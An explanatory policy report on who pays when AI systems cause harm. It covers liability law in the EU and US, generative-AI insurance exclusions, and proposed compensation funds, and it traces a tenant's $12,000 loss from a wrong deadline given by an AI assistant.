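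These arguments are strong against liability for every wrong answer, but much weaker against liability for a fault that the lab knew about and could easily have fixed or warned about. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist in the European Parliament, told Jahangir that it is difficult to assign responsibility along the AI value chain, but it is less difficult when the lab's own files contain dated reports of the same error. A rule limited to such cases would also give labs little reason to withdraw useful answers, because they could avoid liability by acting on the reports. The main danger is that labs might stop collecting reports, so the rule would also have to cover faults they should have known about.

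### Suing over the tenant's $12,000

If the tenant case took place in the EU, the Product Liability Directive would almost certainly not help, even with a brand-new assistant. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and data that people don't use only for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that it does not cover purely financial loss, and the tenant's only loss was $12,000 from a missed deadline. If the stress had caused a recognised illness, the tenant might have a claim for that, but not for the $12,000. The companies could also argue that the loss came from false information, which the directive's introduction says is not a product.

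The tenant therefore couldn't use the directive's disclosure orders or presumptions to recover the money. They would have to rely on national contract or negligence law, where the abandoned AI Liability Directive might have helped. Its disclosure orders would not have covered the housing assistant, which is probably not a high-risk system. But a court could still have presumed that a company's fault led to the wrong answer if proving this would have been excessively difficult for the tenant.

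American law has a similar obstacle, because most states restrict negligence and product liability claims for purely financial loss. But they often allow claims against advisers whose careless advice costs a client money. The charity fits that description best, because it dealt with the tenant directly, knew what the advice was for, and had stopped having a lawyer check it. As in the Air Canada case, blaming the software would be a poor defence. A few states, including New Jersey, still protect many charities from negligence claims by the people they serve, so the result could depend on where the tenant lives.

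The lab would be much harder to sue. It had no relationship with the tenant, and a court might worry that if labs had a duty to protect everyone who indirectly relies on their models, their liability for financial loss would have no limit. The tenant's best answer would be that the reports of wrong deadlines made this loss foreseeable, but the tenant would first have to find out that the reports existed.

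The size of the loss makes a claim against the charity more practical than one against the lab. In California, for example, an individual can claim up to $12,500 in small claims court without a lawyer. This is quick and cheap, but it gives the claimant few ways to get a company's internal records. The tenant could probably prove what the charity did with the advice letter and the court's notice, whereas a case against the lab would need the reports, a replay and an expert.

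The tenant's most realistic lawsuit is against the charity alone. If it succeeded, the charity would owe the full $12,000, although its share in the invented calculation was $4,375. The charity would then have to seek the rest from the software firm and the lab, but the contracts may not allow that.

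## Insurance and compensation funds

Courts leave some victims uncompensated even when someone was clearly at fault. The model that wrote a scam message may be impossible to identify, the software firm responsible may be bankrupt, or the loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit or too large for any company to pay. Compensation of any kind seems rare. *What Comes After Harm?* found it in only 65 incidents, 6.13% of those it examined, and AI companies paid in 53 of the 65. The payments include €3,800 that a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur over autocomplete suggestions, and $2.5 million that the delivery company DoorDash paid to settle a class action about tips.

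Insurance and compensation funds could fill some of these gaps. Liability insurance pays what the insured company owes, so someone still has to show that the company is liable. A compensation fund can pay people from a shared pool of money without requiring them to win a claim against any particular company.

### What business insurance covers

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI losses they had never priced. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" cover to ordinary policies that turned out to cover hacking 20 years ago. Insurers worry that AI can turn a single mistake into thousands of identical claims. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated vision system on a production line lets through an entire defective run before anyone notices.

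The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

| Form | Cover it removes for claims arising from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
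| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and finished work |

Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to adopt ISO's generative AI exclusion forms or their own equivalents by April, according to Insurance Business' *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026). That headline goes further than the evidence, which seems to be a count of state filings by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage found 4,078 filing records by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. But a filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion in that state, so the count doesn't show how many customers have one. An executive at ISO's parent company who had helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according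 to a Claims Journal article that Carrier Management (2026) republished in July.

The AI exclusions that insurers do use are broad. A builder who used AI only for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim that the estimate contributed to.

These forms matter less for the tenant, who lost money, because general liability insurance mostly covers injuries and damaged property. The charity and the software firm would need professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, it applies to any use of AI "by any person or entity". It reportedly also applies to a policyholder's failure to spot AI content that came from someone else. If the charity's policy had this exclusion, its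 insurer could refuse to pay the tenant's claim even though a human caseworker gave the advice.

### Dedicated AI policies

When insurers excluded hacking from general policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance. According to Rosanes, no state-licensed ("admitted") insurer yet offers a product that replaces the excluded AI cover. Some specialist policies exist, mostly through the Lloyd's of London market.

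Armilla AI (2026) raised its maximum cover to $25 million per organisation in January, but it limits cover to $5 million per model, which would pay for only 416 losses of the tenant's size. Testudo, another specialist, offers up to $9.25 million per customer, according to FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*. These amounts would be plenty for one tenant and probably for most software firms, but they would cover little of the loss if one faulty model misled tenants across a country.

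AI labs need far more cover than insurers have provided. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, though Insurance Journal (2025) notes that another person familiar with the matter put the figure much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for model providers. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims or creating its own insurance company, called a captive. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, so it could pay many claims itself. But harmed people would then depend on OpenAI's finances, and they might not be paid if the claims bankrupted it.

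Insurers are also nervous because so many products depend on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one provider's model could lead to claims against thousands of insured businesses at once. The paper advises insurers to consider excluding losses caused by failures at an upstream model provider until they can handle such risks. This is sensible advice for an insurer, but it would be bad for someone like the tenant, because the software firm's policy might pay if the firm had used outdated rules but not if the lab's model was to blame.

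Trout and colleagues think businesses could have AI cover worth billions by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so this forecast is likely to be somewhat optimistic.

### Making insurance compulsory

Many of the companies most likely to go bankrupt are the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the law should require AI developers to carry liability insurance. He prefers this to letting them choose their own safety auditors, because an insurer that misjudges a developer's risks loses its own money.

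Shipping has a simple way to enforce such a requirement. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an oil tanker needs insurance to dock at nearly all the world's major oil terminals. A lab could likewise refuse to sell access to uninsured software firms. If the lab in the tenant case had done this, the firm's bankruptcy might have mattered much less.

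Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. If the law required $1 billion of cover and nobody offered it, the requirement would amount to a ban. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, though this was before the ISO exclusions took effect. It treats catastrophes as a separate problem. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more doubtful about relying on insurance to make AI safer. Even if they are right, compulsory insurance could still be worth having, because it would compensate people when the firm that owes them money is bankrupt.

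It would do nothing, though, for people who can't identify the company that harmed them. They need a fund.

### Who has proposed a fund

In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance backed by a fund, like those many countries have for accidents involving uninsured drivers. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into the fund could have received limited liability in return.

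The European Parliament's resolution of October 2020 proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems be strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, and be required to carry insurance. It would have capped liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other economic losses. Parliament rejected an EU-wide fund paid for with public money as a way to fill gaps in insurance, but it supported national funds for exceptional cases, such as a mass accident that exceeded the limits or harm from a system not yet classed as high-risk. It did not settle who would pay into them. The Commission never turned this plan into law.

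*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposes "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the financial schemes that repay savers when a bank fails. The industry would at least partly fund them. The schemes would pay claims that are extremely hard or impossible to win in court, particularly where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The paper also describes law professor Tracy Pearl's proposal for a fund that would fully compensate deaths and injuries from self-driving vehicle crashes. A sales tax on the vehicles would pay for it. Manufacturers that chose to join would have to share data and take part in efforts to improve their designs. Anyone who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

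Other proposals deal with losses too large for one company to pay. Lawfare argues that an AI attack on infrastructure could do even more damage than Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in losses. No AI firm could pay that much, so the victims would bear the rest, and the firm would have too little reason to prevent the harm. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the leading AI firms share whatever the responsible firm can't pay, which would give each a reason to monitor its competitors. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers might form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, with government backing for the worst cases. Their report's many contributors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, but this doesn't mean either company endorses the idea. No lab seems to have made its own detailed proposal for a fund.

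In September 2026, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI takes part in a crime. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists payments to victims among the penalties, along with fines and suspension of business in the state. The plan isn't really a compensation fund. According to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*, a company would have to be convicted before facing these penalties. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that Uthmeier's office released no full text and didn't specify what a company must have known or intended. Florida's legislature is unlikely to consider the plan before March 2027.

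| Proposal | Who would pay | Who could claim | What they would have to show | Could they still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2020 | Operators' insurers, with national funds for exceptional cases | People harmed by AI systems | Harm caused by the system, without fault if it was high-risk | Yes, up to the limits |
| AI guarantee schemes, 2019 | At least partly the industry | People with claims that courts can't easily handle | Not settled in detail | Probably, where a lawsuit was possible |
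| Pearl's crash fund | Buyers or makers of self-driving vehicles, through a sales tax | People injured in crashes, and families of those killed | Injury or death in such a crash | Not after accepting an award |
| Shared liability, 2025 | Other leading AI firms | Victims of a catastrophe | That the responsible firm is liable and can't pay | Yes |
| Florida, 2026 | The convicted company | Victims of the crime | Nothing themselves, but prosecutors need a conviction | Not specified |

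Florida's plan would do little for the tenant, since giving someone the wrong court deadline is not normally a crime. In Ohio, House Bill 524 would fine companies up to $50,000 for each violation involving chatbots that encourage self-harm. According to the Ohio House, the money would go to a crisis helpline, so it would not compensate the people harmed.

Most of these plans would also cover only one country, although AI products often cross borders. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. The chatbot gives users false health information, and an American fund might exclude those users even though an American lab made the model. Tran discusses pooled international compensation but deliberately doesn't propose a particular institution, partly because governments competing to develop AI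 may not cooperate on paying for its harms.

### Lessons from vaccines, oil and nuclear power

Funds have worked in other industries for decades. The dollar figures for oil are approximate because those funds use an international unit of account.

| Scheme | Who pays | Limit on payments | What a claimant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine injury programme, under a 1986 law | Vaccine makers, through a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents | $250,000 for pain and suffering; medical costs and lost earnings are extra | A listed injury within a set time, or evidence that the vaccine caused it |
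| International oil spill funds | The tanker's owner first, then companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea | About $280 million per spill, or about $1 billion in countries that have joined a supplementary fund | Loss caused by oil from a tanker |
| US nuclear scheme, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 | The site's insurers up to $500 million, then reactor operators, at about $158 million per reactor | Roughly $16 billion per accident | Damage caused by the accident, usually without proof of fault if it was severe |

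#### Vaccines

The vaccine programme has paid more than $5 billion since 1988. Its most useful feature is a list of injuries that it presumes a vaccine caused, such as a severe allergic reaction within hours of certain vaccines. An AI fund could do the same for some harms. For example, it could presume that an AI assistant's wrong answer caused someone to miss a court date if they had received the answer shortly beforehand. A similar presumption for a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would be much harder to justify, because there is far less research on how such conversations affect people.

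People must apply to the US vaccine compensation programme before suing a vaccine maker. They can then reject its decision and go to court, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they can't sue over a vaccine's design. The programme pays reasonable legal fees, even for many people who lose. Its $250,000 limit has stayed the same since 1986, while prices have roughly tripled, so any limit in an AI fund should rise with inflation.

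#### Oil

The oil spill funds can pay even if nobody knows which ship spilled the oil, provided the claimant proves that it came from a tanker. A similar fund for AI could pay a person harmed by a fake image if they show that an AI model made it, even if they can't identify the model or the lab that developed it.

The oil spill funds also collect money from the companies that receive the oil. The AI equivalent might be a levy on cloud companies and large deployers. This would bring in money from products built on open-weight models even if the developer earns nothing from them. The oil spill funds cover some purely financial losses too, such as those of fishermen who can't fish. The tenant would benefit from a similar rule, because many liability laws exclude such losses.

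The main weakness, that the money available can fall far short of the damage, became clear after the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002. About €172 million was available, and the fund at first paid claimants only 15% of their losses. The supplementary fund was set up afterwards.

#### Nuclear power

Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators pay into the second layer of coverage only after an accident exhausts the first, so billions of dollars do not sit idle. No accident has yet required the second layer. Insurers paid only about $71 million over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

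The system depends on having many operators that can pay. The United States has about 95 reactors but only a handful of leading AI labs. If six labs split a $16 billion bill equally, each would owe about $2.7 billion, and the accident might have caused investors to pull out of all six at once.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that an accident can cause more damage than the scheme's cap requires the industry to pay for. Congress has promised to consider further help if the money runs out, but has not guaranteed it.

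### How Anthropic's settlement with authors works

AI companies already have some experience of paying large groups of people. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it downloaded from pirate websites. The settlement covers about 482,000 works, or about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own money to pay, though EconoFact notes that the amount was unclear.

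The claims process is fairly simple:

1. The lawyers compiled a list of eligible works by comparing the pirated files with copyright records.
2. Authors and publishers could search the list online.
3. Those with a listed work filed a claim and said who else had rights in it.
4. An independent administrator checks the claims and divides the money, by default equally between author and publisher for many books.
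5. People who preferred to sue separately could leave the settlement before a deadline.

Claimants did not have to prove how many sales they had lost. A flat payment made sense because investigating the losses for almost half a million works would have been extremely expensive. An AI fund could likewise make flat payments for common small losses and reserve detailed investigations for serious ones.

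But clear rules also exclude people. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files, but its copyright settlement covered fewer books, partly because many files were duplicates and partly because it left out books whose owners had not registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. An author whose book was left out for this reason might have been just as angry about the copying and received nothing.

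Personal harms would be much harder to list than copied books. Lawyers in the copyright case against Anthropic could identify the books from the company's files, but there is no similar record of tenants who lost money after an AI model gave them a wrong answer. The lawyers could also assume that copying one novel was much like copying another, whereas the harm from a wrong court deadline might range from nothing to the loss of a home.

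### What an AI levy might cost

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that an AI compensation fund makes 2,000 awards a year, averaging $50,000 each. The awards cost $100 million, and administration adds 15%, bringing the total to $115 million. If the AI industry's annual revenue is $100 billion, a levy of 0.115% of revenue would cover the fund. A company with $1 million in annual AI revenue would owe $1,150.

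The cost could be much higher than this, because 2,000 awards may be far too few. If one in 50,000 of the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 made a successful claim each year, the fund would make 10,000 awards and need a levy of 0.575%. Even that levy would put few AI companies out of business.

A single large event could exhaust a compensation fund. If one faulty model led to 100,000 claims of $50,000 each, the awards alone would total $5 billion, as much as in 50 ordinary years. A fund that held one ordinary year's awards in reserve, or $100 million, could pay each person only $1,000.

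Companies could pay more after such an event, as reactor operators would. Spread over ten years, $5 billion is $500 million a year, or 0.5% of the industry's revenue. The industry could probably afford that, but people who had lost their homes couldn't wait ten years. The fund would need to borrow the money immediately and repay it from the levy, and lenders would want a government guarantee in case the industry shrank.

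The public might reasonably object to the government helping to cover harm from AI. Tran notes that governments help to cover vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents partly because vaccines and energy benefit everybody, and questions whether AI always does. As a compromise, the government could lend to the fund without promising to pay for the harm.

### Objections to a fund

**Companies might take less care.** If everyone pays the same rate, a careless lab shifts much of the cost of its mistakes onto careful ones. The usual solution is a risk-rated levy, under which companies with worse records pay more, but the levy in the example is too small for this to matter much. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would pay $23 million at the standard rate. If the safest labs paid half that rate and the riskiest paid one and a half times as much as the standard, the difference would also be $23 million,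 about a tenth of one percent of the lab's revenue. A lab could easily decide that releasing a model a month early was worth more.

A compensation fund would be more effective if it could recover its money from companies at fault. For example, it could pay 2,000 people harmed by a model's error, then bring one case against the lab that had ignored reports of the error. The fund would have lawyers and technical experts, which most of those people lack. The money it recovered would also lower the levy for everyone else who pays it. Recovery would work poorly against a bankrupt firm or an unidentified lab, but the fund exists partly to cover those losses.

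**People might make false claims.** An AI model can produce a convincing fake conversation in seconds, so a screenshot wouldn't be enough evidence. The fund could ask companies for the log and check it against the claim, though a company that deletes its logs after 30 days may have nothing to send. The fund should not automatically reject a claim for this reason, because claimants don't control how long a company keeps records.

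If the fund spent an extra $5,000 on thorough checks of each of the 2,000 successful claims, the total cost would be $10 million. That would be worthwhile only if the checks stopped more than 200 false awards of $50,000 each. Random checks, with closer attention to large claims, would probably be better value.

**The companies that pay could gain control of the fund.** They would benefit from a short list of eligible harms and strict rules of evidence. Pearl's fund is somewhat exposed to this because manufacturers could choose not to join, and might threaten to leave if it became too generous. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Having officials attached to a federal court decide the claims, as in the vaccine programme, would also help. The companies could still give evidence about how their models work.

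A cap on liability moves part of the loss onto victims, as it did for the *Prestige* claimants. Reactor operators provide a large pool of money in return for their limited liability. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 seems to require much less of developers. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would limit lawsuits over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage if the developer hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports, neither of which requires it to set aside money for victims.

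The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would make leading developers strictly liable for catastrophes, on the grounds that the harm could be too great for victims or deployers to absorb or insure. But the developer may not be able to cover the harm either. If a lab worth $50 billion does $125 billion of damage, victims could still be $75 billion short after taking everything it has.

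A compensation fund has to limit what it pays because its money is finite, but the liability of the company at fault doesn't need a cap. Victims could take the fund's payment quickly and keep the right to sue that company for the rest. The company would object that it had already paid the levy, but drivers who pay for insurance also remain responsible for damage above their policy's limit.

### What a fund would do for the tenant

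Few existing proposals would pay the tenant. Pearl's fund covers only death and injury, shared liability applies to catastrophes, and the Florida plan requires a crime. The European Parliament's national funds were for exceptional cases. The AI guarantee schemes come closest, because they are meant for claims that courts can't easily handle.

Suppose such a scheme covered financial losses and the software firm was insolvent. If each company owed only its own share, the tenant could collect $5,750 from the lab and the charity, and the fund could pay the remaining $6,250. The fund could then claim whatever was left in the firm's bankruptcy, perhaps a few hundred dollars.

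The fund could also pay the tenant the full $12,000 at the start and collect the lab's and the charity's shares itself. Its legal costs would be higher, but the tenant would deal with only one organisation and have the money while it could still help prevent an eviction.
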